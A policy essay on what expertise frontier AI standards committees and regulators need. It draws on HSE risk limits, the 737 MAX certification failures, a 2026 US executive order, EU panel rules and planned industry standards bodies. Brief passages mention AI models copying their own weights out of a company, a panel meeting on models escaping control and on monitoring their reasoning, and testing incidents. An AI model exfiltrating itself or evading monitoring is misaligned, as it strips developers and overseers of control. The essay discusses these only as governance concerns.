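Engineers can estimate the chance that a chemical plant will kill a particular neighbour this year, but they cannot calculate what the limit should be. Britain's Health and Safety Executive (HSE) set it at 1 in 10,000 for the public. HSE had facts to guide it, since 1 in 1,000 was about the highest annual risk of death that British workers ordinarily accepted. But HSE still chose to use the most dangerous ordinary jobs as a guide and to make the public's limit ten times stricter. The usual argument for a stricter limit is that workers are paid and know about the danger, while a neighbour may get no benefit and have no say.

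A committee that borrows the numbers without the reasoning behind them can go wrong. HSE meant its limits for individuals mainly for people exposed to a particular workplace or plant, whereas a frontier model could put a whole country at risk. Britain has about 69 million people, so a developer could keep each person's yearly risk of death at the upper limit of 1 in 10,000 and still expect 6,900 deaths a year. The limit for large accidents also applies to one site at a time. Ten developers that each just met it would together have about a 1 in 500 chance of such an accident every year.

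Judgement comes into the cost side as well. Suppose a precaution costs £250,000 and halves the yearly chance of a 50-death accident, from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 20,000, for 20 years. On average it would prevent

50 × 0.00005 × 20 = 0.05 deaths.

In 2001 HSE valued preventing one death at about £1 million, so the benefit is £50,000 and the precaution costs five times as much. An engineer can supply the cost and the probabilities, but HSE has no fixed formula for deciding whether five times is "grossly disproportionate". That test came from the Court of Appeal, which set it out in 1949 in a case about a miner killed when an underground roadway collapsed.

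Officials have a claim to set the limit because they answer to elected politicians and have to explain themselves in public, not because they know better than engineers what a life is worth. But before they choose a number, they should ask specialists whether anyone can measure it. Nobody could show that a language model meets a limit of one catastrophe in a million years, for example, whereas evaluators could test the less ambitious five-percentage-point limit in the worked safety case.

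### What the FAA did not know about the 737 MAX

Two Boeing 737 MAX aircraft crashed, in October 2018 and March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, a faulty sensor set off flight-control software called MCAS, which repeatedly pushed the nose down while the pilots tried to raise it.

Boeing had added MCAS because the MAX's larger engines made it handle differently from older 737s in some manoeuvres. At first the software acted only when a sensor showed the nose at a steep angle to the airflow and the aircraft was also under a high g-force. It could move the horizontal tail by at most 0.6 degrees at a time. In 2016, after test flights, Boeing extended MCAS to low speeds. It also dropped the g-force condition and raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, so a single faulty angle sensor could now trigger a much stronger movement.

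The FAA lets manufacturers' employees approve parts of a design on its behalf. The US Transportation Department's inspector general found that by November 2016 the FAA had delegated 79 of the 737 MAX's 91 certification plans to Boeing. Roughly 45 FAA staff oversaw about 1,500 Boeing employees who did this work. Boeing had presented MCAS, the plane's new flight-control software, as a small change to an existing system, so the FAA paid it little attention. The FAA's flight-test staff learned of the 2016 redesign of MCAS, but key certification engineers and the officials who set pilot training told the inspector general they had not known about it. A review panel from the FAA, NASA and nine foreign aviation authorities concluded in October 2019 that information about MCAS had reached the FAA in fragments, through groups that had little contact with one another.

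The House Committee on Transportation and Infrastructure reported in September 2020 that Boeing had also withheld an unfavourable test result. In a 2012 simulator session, a Boeing test pilot took more than ten seconds to respond to an unwanted MCAS activation and judged the result catastrophic. Boeing's safety analysis assumed that pilots would react within four seconds. Some Boeing employees authorised to act for the FAA knew about the session, but the committee found no sign that they had told the regulator. In 2021 Boeing admitted that two of its technical pilots had deceived the FAA about MCAS.

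The FAA's decision to leave the aircraft flying after the first crash did not depend on anything Boeing concealed. After that crash, FAA analysts estimated that an uncorrected MCAS could cause about 15 more fatal crashes over the fleet's life of about 45 years, or one every three years. The FAA reminded pilots how to respond while Boeing worked on a fix, and the second crash came less than five months after the first. An official with no engineering training could have asked whether the estimated crash rate was tolerable even for a few months.

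The US grounded the MAX for 20 months. Boeing changed MCAS to compare two sensors and act only once per event, and pilots now train for it in a simulator. In December 2020 Congress passed a law requiring manufacturers to disclose safety-critical information, including later changes, and requiring the FAA to approve each of the manufacturers' employees who act on the agency's behalf. The FAA must also do its own check of the assumptions about pilots' behaviour before it delegates findings on a critical system. Those reforms dealt mostly with design. In January 2024 a panel blew out of a new MAX in flight because bolts were missing, and American accident investigators blamed Boeing's factory supervision and criticised the FAA's oversight.

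A committee that relies on companies' statements about their systems could repeat the FAA's mistake even if no one lies to it, because an accurate description becomes wrong when the company changes the system. The committee should require companies to correct earlier answers, and have one member read everything a company has said about a given system. It should also ask for the results of tests that went badly, and give company engineers a way to speak to it without their employer's permission.

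The case shows that expertise is of little use to a regulator who has an outdated description. It does not show that generalists would have done worse, since the people at the FAA were mostly aerospace specialists. Boeing had tested how pilots reacted to unwanted MCAS activation, but without the other alarms that a failed sensor would also set off. American accident investigators recommended that the FAA make manufacturers account for such alarms. A rule that relies on staff to stop a misbehaving model also needs realistic assumptions about how they will respond. OpenAI's on-call staff, for example, received an alert two weeks before the Hugging Face breach and allowed the test run to continue.

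### Whether a regulator can avoid delegation

In March 2019 the FAA's acting head, Daniel Elwell, told the Senate that ending delegation would take about 10,000 more employees and $1.8 billion. The engineers who design a part also tend to know it best, and a regulator who repeated all their work would be slower and might still miss the fault. A committee appointed by the US transportation secretary defended the delegation system in January 2020, and the international panel criticised how the FAA supervised it but did not ask for its abolition. Flying had also become much safer over the decades in which manufacturers did this work.

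I find this a convincing case for delegating most of an AI committee's work, including most of the fact-finding, but it does not justify delegating the decision about what the regulator gets to see. The FAA could safely have left thousands of routine calculations to Boeing if it had insisted on reviewing any change that let one sensor move the tail. It also had test pilots, engineers and a long record of public accident investigations to help it decide what to review. An AI committee would have much less to draw on, so it should start by delegating less.

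### Model review under Executive Order 14409

Under Executive Order 14409, signed in June 2026, the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and CISA lead the design of a classified benchmark of hacking ability. The NSA's director decides which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can voluntarily give the government up to 30 days' access to such a model before they release it to "trusted partners", a selected group that gets it early. The order does not authorise a compulsory licence.

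Anthropic, OpenAI and Google commented on a draft of the framework, which was ready by its August deadline, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). But Axios' *White House plans to keep AI framework under wraps* (2026) reported that only participating companies were to see the details. People briefed on the text told Axios that it covers closed models with "state-of-the-art" capabilities and national security risks but clearly defines neither term (*Scoop*, 2026). In late August, an NSA official would not say which companies were taking part, according to DiMolfetta's *NSA wants access to 'all' AI models, top official says* (2026).

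More than 25 organisations asked the White House in September to publish the framework. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reports that smaller and open-source developers had largely been left out of the preview. The text was still secret on 13 October, when *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* (Conner, 2026) listed what outsiders could not find out. It appears not to have been released by early December.

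People disagree about how voluntary the review is. On 12 June, the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its Mythos and Fable models from public use. Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear* called the decision arbitrary because it rested on no formal test or agreed threshold. Two weeks later, OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* argues that these steps are in effect a licensing system. Conner also wrote that article, so it is not a second opinion. Both episodes happened before the framework was finished, and they are better evidence of pressure on the companies than of how the framework works.

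There is a good reason to keep part of the process secret: a classified benchmark stops adversaries from learning which attacks the government can detect. Hickok (2026), a critic of the order, accepts this in *Transparency and Accountability Gaps in Trump's New AI Executive Order*. But De Mooy (2026) points out in *Five Questions the US Government Should Answer* that under export controls on encryption, the government kept its assessment methods secret while publishing the key lengths that triggered a review. She wants the same for AI, along with written reasons, an appeal to a different authority, and a maximum review period after which the developer may release the model by default.

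An official could draft all of that, except the list of capabilities that trigger a review, without knowing how a model works. Critics haven't seen the framework, and it may already include some of these protections, but a developer outside the process can't know whether it does.

The NSA has expertise in hacking, but it both helps to set the threshold and decides which models cross it. The Federation of American Scientists' *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (2026) warns that nobody outside the agency is responsible for catching its errors. The paper suggests having federally funded research centres such as MIT Lincoln Laboratory, which don't depend on money from the developers they would assess, check the NSA's work. The Commerce Department's testing centre, CAISSI, could have given the public a second view, but it has stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated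 Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

Six companies signed a separate voluntary agreement, the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in September. CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) gives the deadlines they later accepted. Each company is to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026 and to have minimum standards for its internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor could therefore be in place for a month before there is a standard to audit against.

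### Learning enough to question an expert

A generalist on the committee can leave the mathematics of training to others, but has to notice when an answer does not support the conclusion drawn from it. A few questions would go a long way:

| Question for the expert | What the member must know to use the answer |
|---|---|
| What has changed since you last told us about this system? | More training or new tools can change what a model does |
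| How many attempts is that result based on? | Small tests leave a wide range of possible success rates |
| Did the model fail because it couldn't do the task, or because the testers didn't try hard enough? | A low score has more than one explanation |
| Which of these numbers did you measure, and which did somebody choose? | An estimate of risk differs from a limit on it |
| Who in your company disagrees, and may we talk to them? | The company decides which of its experts the committee hears |

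There is no good evidence on whether officials can learn this for AI, but research on other subjects suggests that many would struggle without training. *Asking the Gatekeepers* (Gatowski et al., 2001) surveyed 400 American state judges, whose work includes deciding whether to admit expert evidence. Most supported having this responsibility, but only about one in 20 clearly understood what an error rate is.

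Basic critical thinking can be taught. In a randomised trial of more than 10,000 primary-school children in Uganda, Nsangi and colleagues (2017) gave some of the children a term of lessons on judging claims about medical treatments. Afterwards, 69 per cent of those who had the lessons passed a test, compared with 27 per cent of those who had not. But the researchers had also developed the test, and answering test questions is easier than challenging a confident witness.

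The closest evidence comes from American competition law. *Is Antitrust Too Complicated for Generalist Judges?* (Baye and Wright, 2011) found that parties appealed decisions less often when the judge had taken a basic economics course. Cases with complex economic evidence led to more appeals, and Baye and Wright concluded that some were too complicated for generalists. Judges chose whether to take the course, so those who took it may have been better at economics already, and a decision that nobody appeals can still be wrong.

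This suggests that a short course could prepare an official to ask the questions in the table, but probably not to settle a dispute between two builders about reinforcement learning. Settling one would take something closer to the years Collins spent among the physicists.

Who teaches the course also matters. *Ideas Have Consequences*, by Ash, Chen and Naidu, found that federal judges ruled against regulatory agencies more often after attending an economics programme with business funding. The training affected their decisions, which is a reason not to let AI companies run the committee's course. Engineers from open training projects such as Marin and Olmo could teach much of it instead.

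## How existing bodies define and fill expert seats

Several organisations have already had to decide who counts as an AI expert. None of the written rules described below requires an expert to have trained a frontier model, although the people applying them have sometimes picked people who used to build such models.

### The EU's scientific panel

A scientific panel of 60 outside experts advises the European Commission's AI Office, which enforces the EU's rules on general-purpose models. The panel can warn the office about a dangerous model, and it helps decide how to test and classify models. Its members have to judge much the same evidence as a standards committee, although the panel doesn't write standards.

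In the European Commission's *Call for expression of interest for the establishment of a scientific panel* (2025), candidates had to show expertise in at least one of eight fields:

- evaluating what models can do, tend to do and cause
- methods of risk assessment, including safety cases
- technical precautions, such as safety training, filters and data cleaning
- misuse and other harms to society, from biological weapons to discrimination
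- hacking with the help of AI
- protecting a developer's weights, algorithms and data
- risks that come from the models themselves, such as deception and loss of control
- measuring training compute

The list covers evaluation, security and risk analysis well. It covers training and scaling only in part, through compute measurement, safety training and data cleaning, and no field is about running large training jobs. Since a candidate needs expertise in only one field, the rule also doesn't guarantee that the panel will include, say, a security engineer. The Commission had to ensure a mix of expertise when it chose among the candidates.

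Candidates also needed "a PhD in a relevant area OR equivalent experience" and "proven scientific impact" on AI research or the study of AI's effects. The second condition favours academics. An engineer who has spent five years keeping training runs stable at a frontier company may have published nothing, because the company keeps that work secret.

The rules on nationality are more precise than those on expertise. The panel should have at least one member from each of 30 countries (the EU's 27 members plus Norway, Iceland and Liechtenstein), provided a suitable person applies and the panel still covers the necessary fields. This rule can determine the nationality of half the members, but no seat is reserved for any field. At most 12 members may come from outside those countries, and 11 do. Frontier training happens mainly in the United States, so the limit probably leaves the Commission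 fewer model builders to choose from, though many Europeans work at American companies.

### Leaving a job to apply

The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/454* (2025), which set up the panel, requires members to be "neither an employee nor in a contractual relationship" with an AI provider during their term, if the tie could affect their independence. The call for candidates extended this requirement back to the day a person applied. A builder at OpenAI would have had to resign before knowing whether the Commission would select them. Members are paid only for particular tasks, so few people would give up a salary at a frontier company for the chance of a seat. In practice, the panel can recruit only those builders who had already left for other reasons.

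Applications closed on 14 September 2025, and the Commission announced the appointments on 1 June 2026. Someone who left a frontier company just before the deadline would have been away from its training runs for more than eight months by the announcement and almost 33 months by the end of a two-year term.

The Commission deals with past employment through disclosure. Candidates had to declare jobs, consultancies and research funding from the previous five years, along with larger current investments and relevant interests of close family. The Commission publishes these declarations. It does not impose a cooling-off period like the one Brundage and colleagues want for auditors. Disclosure seems the better choice for a committee that needs recent knowledge of model training, provided the other members read the declarations.

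A majority of the panel's members must support a formal warning about a model, so three specialists in reinforcement learning who draft one have to persuade 28 others. To get confidential information from a company, the member leading the task needs support from at least a third of the panel, and the AI Office can still refuse. If it agrees, only that member and the others assigned to the task may see the material. Most of those who vote on the warning may therefore have to rely on their colleagues' account of the evidence. A standards committee with confidential evidence would face the same problem, so its members would need enough technical fluency to question the few who had seen the data.

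### Rules for evaluators and auditors

Companies can sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI to show that they comply with the AI Act. Signatories must use qualified outside evaluators for models that pose systemic risk. The Future of Life Institute's *Pre-deployment External Safety Testing* (2025) summarises the required qualifications as relevant technical expertise, either academic or professional, plus strict security and confidentiality. A signatory does not need outside evaluators if its model is already proven comparably safe, or if it can't find any despite reasonable efforts.

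That last exemption means a demanding qualification rule could backfire, because the fewer people who qualify, the more easily a company can claim that nobody was available. A rule that evaluators must have trained a frontier model would shrink the pool more than almost any other, and most of the people left would have worked for the company being evaluated or one of its rivals.

The *Code of Practice for GPAI Safety Security* (2025) also defines independence more strictly than the panel does. An outside evaluator must have "no financial, operational, or management dependence on the Signatory" and be free from the Signatory's control in reaching conclusions. It's unclear whether METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol would qualify, given OpenAI's right to block some of METR's conclusions. A committee that borrowed this definition should also require that evaluators be free to publish.

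One participant lobbying over a draft of the code asked the drafters to remove "overly detailed credentials" for the companies' own evaluation teams, arguing that people with varied expertise design better tests. Companies have an obvious interest in hiring whom they like, but the argument has some merit. People who knew mathematics or software revealed the faults in FrontierMath and SWE-bench, and a narrow list of AI credentials might have excluded them.

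ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, sets requirements for organisations that audit and certify AI management systems, which are the policies and procedures a company uses to control its use of AI. It requires auditors to be competent in AI and in auditing such procedures. They may audit a bank that buys a chatbot or a company that trains one, so requiring all of them to have experience training frontier models would make little sense. A certificate is evidence that a company has a process for assessing risk, but much weaker evidence that a particular model is safe.

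In the versions that California legislators debated in 2025, SB 813 would have had the state designate private bodies to certify AI models, and AB 1405 would have required AI auditors to enrol with a state agency. A public register helps customers and courts find out who carried out an audit, but enrolment alone doesn't test an auditor's competence.

The Air Navigation Commission of the International Civil Aviation Organization recommends changes to the world's technical standards for flying. Article 56 of the Chicago Convention, the 1944 treaty that established the organization, requires the commission's members to have "suitable qualifications and experience in the science and practice of aeronautics".

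| Text | Whom it covers | Knowledge it names | Experience of building models |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU call for the scientific panel | Advisers to the AI Office | Evaluation, security and risk analysis; training and scaling only in part | Not required |
| EU code of practice | Outside evaluators | Technical expertise relevant to evaluation | Not required; academic or professional expertise is enough |
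| ISO/IEC 42006 | Auditors of AI management systems | AI, and the procedures for managing it and its risks | No requirement to have trained a frontier model |
| Chicago Convention, Article 56 | Members of the Air Navigation Commission | The science and practice of aeronautics | Not applicable; practical experience of aviation is required |

Of these, only the aviation rule requires everyone to have practical experience of the field. But the practice of aeronautics includes flying aircraft, controlling air traffic and certifying designs, so a pilot who has never built an aeroplane can qualify. The closest equivalent for frontier AI would accept experience of training, testing, securing or operating a model.

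The treaty also gives technical experts control of drafting standards and leaves the decision about acceptable risk to governments. Governments nominate the experts, who are supposed to use their own judgement rather than represent the country that nominated them. The organisation's Council, made up of states, then decides by a two-thirds vote whether to adopt what they recommend. This arrangement has worked in a field with a great deal of shared experience, where experts can consult decades of accident reports.

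### Who got the seats

Most members of the EU panel work in academia, and the others work in public bodies, independent research or civil society, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel*. The chair, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, studies AI risk at Cambridge. The Commission's *AI Act enforcement gets independent expert support* (2026) lists frontier AI, engineering and technical auditing among the panel's areas of experience.

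A few members have worked at leading AI companies. Jacob Hilton is the clearest example of someone who has built models. At OpenAI, he helped train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. He left in 2023, before OpenAI released its first reasoning model, so he would know how a grader can go wrong but, like most of the panel, would have to learn about today's reinforcement learning runs from others. Kamilė Lukošiūtė did research at Anthropic and Karl Tuyls at DeepMind. Miles Brundage, who led the paper on frontier AI auditing, worked on policy at OpenAI, so his time there doesn't show that he can judge a training method.

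Evaluators are better represented. Marius Hobbhahn co-founded Apollo Research, Adam Gleave co-founded FAR.AI, and Hjalmar Wijk and Michael Chen have worked at METR. The independence rule is hard to apply to evaluators. Apollo has an agreement to place a team inside OpenAI, and the rule covers a member's own contracts but does not specify how to treat those of the member's employer. The declaration form does cover support that a member's research organisation has received from interested companies. If the Commission excluded everyone whose organisation works with a developer, it would lose many of the people who have tested unreleased models.

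On 9 October 2026 the panel held a special meeting about models escaping control, the monitoring of their reasoning, and AI that improves itself. People who have recently built models have an advantage on these subjects, so the record of that meeting would help show whether former staff and outside evaluators could supply the missing knowledge. The Commission publishes the panel's opinions, except for confidential material.

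Drafting the EU code of practice was closer to the work of a standards committee, because the drafters had to write requirements. The Commission chose independent experts to lead the drafting, and the companies contributed through meetings and written comments. Yoshua Bengio, Matthias Samwald and Markus Anderljung were among those who led the safety chapter, and all three now sit on the scientific panel. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign.

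The drafters handled some of the technical material well. Their definition of "insider threats", published in July 2025, includes AI models that copy their own weights out of the company. The SL5 task force still had no specific measures against this danger in its first standard. The drafters' description of an outside attacker also matches RAND's third security level almost exactly, with the budget in euros instead of dollars. They seem to have got this knowledge from a published report. But naming a threat is easier than writing a measure that stops it, and the chapter is good partly because the companies commented on it.

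### Committees that anyone can join

An American project to write a frontier AI standard takes the opposite approach to selection. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisation behind it, the InterNational Committee for Information Technology Standards (INCITS). ANSI's *Help Shape Standards for Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) is an open invitation to industry, government, academia and civil society. It includes no test of expertise, and anyone interested can write to INCITS. The project, INCITS 594202x, is meant to produce a framework for managing the distinctive risks of the most capable general-purpose systems, from identifying a risk to treating it.

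ANSI's general rules protect the balance of interests on a committee. No category of member, such as producers or users, should normally hold more than a third of the votes on a safety standard, and none should hold a majority on other standards. These limits can stop developers from outvoting everyone else, but they don't ensure that the other members understand what they are voting on. A bank that buys AI models would count as a user even if its representative knew as little about how models are trained as the average customer.

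The invitation doesn't show who has joined. Chris Meserole, who runs the Frontier Model Forum, endorsed the project and chaired a discussion of the subject in July with people from Microsoft, NIST and the University of California, Berkeley. That suggests interest from industry, government and academia, but the conference speakers may not be members. In an open committee, people whose employers pay for their time tend to do most of the drafting, a complaint Roberts and Ziosi's interviewees made about ISO.

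Each country's national standards body decides which experts to send to the European committee, CEN-CENELEC JTC 21, so there is no common entrance test. The national delegations vote. Most of the committee's work supports the AI Act's rules for high-risk uses such as recruitment or medical devices, not the rules for frontier models. James Gealy, the former spacecraft engineer, co-edits one of its standards.

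In January 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, a group that campaigns against business lobbying, reported that more than half of the committee members it had identified worked for companies or consultancies, and fewer than one in ten came from civil society. The figures record members' employers rather than their technical knowledge. A consultant may know nothing about training models, and a company may send a lawyer, so a committee with a corporate majority may include no one who builds AI models.

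The committee then fell behind. In October 2025 CEN and CENELEC allowed small groups of experts already active in the work to finish the most delayed drafts, and let a standard skip its final vote if members had approved it at the previous stage. Under a deadline, the choice of those few experts mattered more than the committee's full membership. A frontier AI committee that expects to revise its text every few months should decide in advance who will write urgent drafts, and include people with all four kinds of knowledge in that group.

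### The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI

Google, OpenAI and Anthropic plan to call their joint standards body the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. In September 2026 they hoped to launch it by the end of the year or early in 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* (2026). It appears not to have launched yet. Stan reported that nobody had set out its enforcement powers. Stan also reported that the companies had first wanted federal oversight, until a draft executive order failed to win enough support in the Trump administration.

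The fullest public account of its possible leaders comes from a Chinese summary of the same story, by 李 (2026), in *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*. The working group was considering these people for the posts of chief executive, chair and scientific adviser:

- Sriram Krishnan, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration
- Arati Prabhakar, who ran the White House science office under President Biden
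- Condoleezza Rice, the former secretary of state
- David Friedberg, an entrepreneur and investor
- Beth Barnes, who founded METR, as a scientific adviser
- Paul Christiano, a member of the OpenAI Foundation's board and an adviser to the US government's testing centre, also as a scientific adviser

The group had not yet approached some of them, and it was unclear whether all were still under consideration. If the list is right, the two people with the most relevant technical experience, Barnes and Christiano, would have advisory posts. Both did alignment research at OpenAI, and Christiano, who left in 2021, helped develop the method of training models on human preferences. The others would bring political experience, government contacts or, in Prabhakar's case, a background in applied physics and research management.

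That would leave open who approves the technical text, though it may be a sensible way to run an organisation. The authority is expected to support testing before release, set rules for reporting incidents and certify auditors. An adviser can explain why a proposed test is too easy, but a chief executive who has to keep the support of three companies may still accept the test. Giving advisers a vote, or at least the right to publish a dissent, would make their advice harder to ignore.

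Both advisers would also have conflicts of interest. METR might apply for certification under rules its founder had helped to write, and Christiano's board seat ties him to one of the companies the authority would supervise. Such conflicts arise because few people know the subject. The EU panel's rules might require each of them to explain these ties in a public declaration, and the authority could easily adopt the same requirement.

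The scope is also in dispute. Meta and the developers of many open models are not expected to be in the first round of assessments, although the authority's standards could cover them later if their models became capable enough. The Straits Times reported that Aidan Gomez, who heads the Canadian AI company Cohere, has accused the leading American companies of forming a "cartel" in the name of safety. He accepts the need for guardrails but objects to how the companies are choosing who writes them. Cohere competes with those companies, but its engineers also train large models, so a seat for someone like Gomez would add a model builder who doesn't depend on the three founders.

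### Whether governments can recruit builders

Britain has the best record of recruiting experts. In 2023 it set up what became the Frontier AI Taskforce, gave it £100 million and appointed the technology investor Ian Hogarth as chair. When Hogarth arrived that June, his department had one full-time researcher in frontier AI. By September the taskforce had recruited people who had worked at DeepMind, Microsoft and several safety organisations, and at the end of October it claimed 150 years of combined experience in frontier AI research.

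Combined years of experience are a poor measure of the expertise a committee needs. Fifteen people with ten years each have the same total as 75 people with two years each, and the total doesn't show how many of them have trained a large model. Individual appointments are more informative. The taskforce hired Jade Leung, who had worked on governance at OpenAI. Its successor, AISI, soon recruited Geoffrey Irving from Google DeepMind, where he had led research on making language models safe.

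By 2025 AISI had more than 100 technical staff and advertised research posts at up to about £145,000 a year, far below what a senior researcher can earn at a frontier company. Evidently some experienced people will take a large pay cut for this work. They may be drawn by early access to models and a chance to influence policy, and a part-time committee could offer less of both. The people willing to leave frontier companies may also be those most worried about the risks, which would affect how a committee of them votes.

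The AI Security Institute (AISI) is now moving closer to standards work. In *Towards technical best practice for frontier AI development* (2026), it commits to helping companies and other governments develop practices that could later inform formal standards. It stresses that it isn't trying to impose requirements. A committee could therefore draw on AISI staff as drafters or consulted experts without asking a government agency to act as regulator.

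The American centre, CAISSI, is in a weaker position. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that it receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of the budget of its British counterpart, AISI. If each researcher cost $400,000 a year in salary, computing power and overheads, $10 million would pay for 25 people and AISI's roughly $80 million for 200. CAISSI has lost staff, and the head of its parent institute is its acting director. Two former officials said anonymously that the White House had asked CAISSI's staff to report to it informally. Critics worry that this will let politics influence the findings, while others hope it will bring the centre more attention and money.

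Money doesn't explain all of the difference. The US government also recruited a prominent former builder, Christiano, as head of safety at the centre's predecessor in 2024. But in April 2026 the administration dismissed a new director within days of hiring him. An experienced researcher with a choice of employers would notice that. Fixed terms and limits on dismissal might attract as many builders to a standards committee as a higher fee would.

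Two countries are too few to separate the effects of budget, politics and luck. Google DeepMind also has its headquarters in London, which gives AISI experienced people to recruit within commuting distance. A government without a frontier company nearby would probably find it harder to copy AISI's success.

### Comparing what the committees write

These examples don't show which mix of members writes the best standard, because nobody has compared the standards written by committees with different memberships. The EU panel has been in place only since June, the Standards Authority exists mainly as a plan, and INCITS is still developing its framework. Even a well-qualified committee can write a bad standard if it has too little time or its members have to please their employers.

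A comparison may become possible once INCITS and the Standards Authority publish their texts. Reviewers could remove the names from both texts and ask auditors to apply them, along with the safety chapter of the EU code, to the incidents of 2026. The reviewers could then count the failures each text would have prevented. For example, a text might have required the tester to check for an open internet connection, or stopped OpenAI from restarting its hacking tests after two days. The two later texts would have an advantage because their writers had read about the incidents, so the reviewers would also need some failures that happened after all three texts were finished.

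A small trial would be quicker. An organiser could give several groups of drafters the same brief and two days to complete it. Some groups would have a recent builder as a voting member, some would have a builder available only to answer questions, and some would have neither. Engineers and auditors could then look for loopholes in the clauses without knowing which group had written them. Ten groups of each kind would need 20 builders for two days, which the companies could spare.
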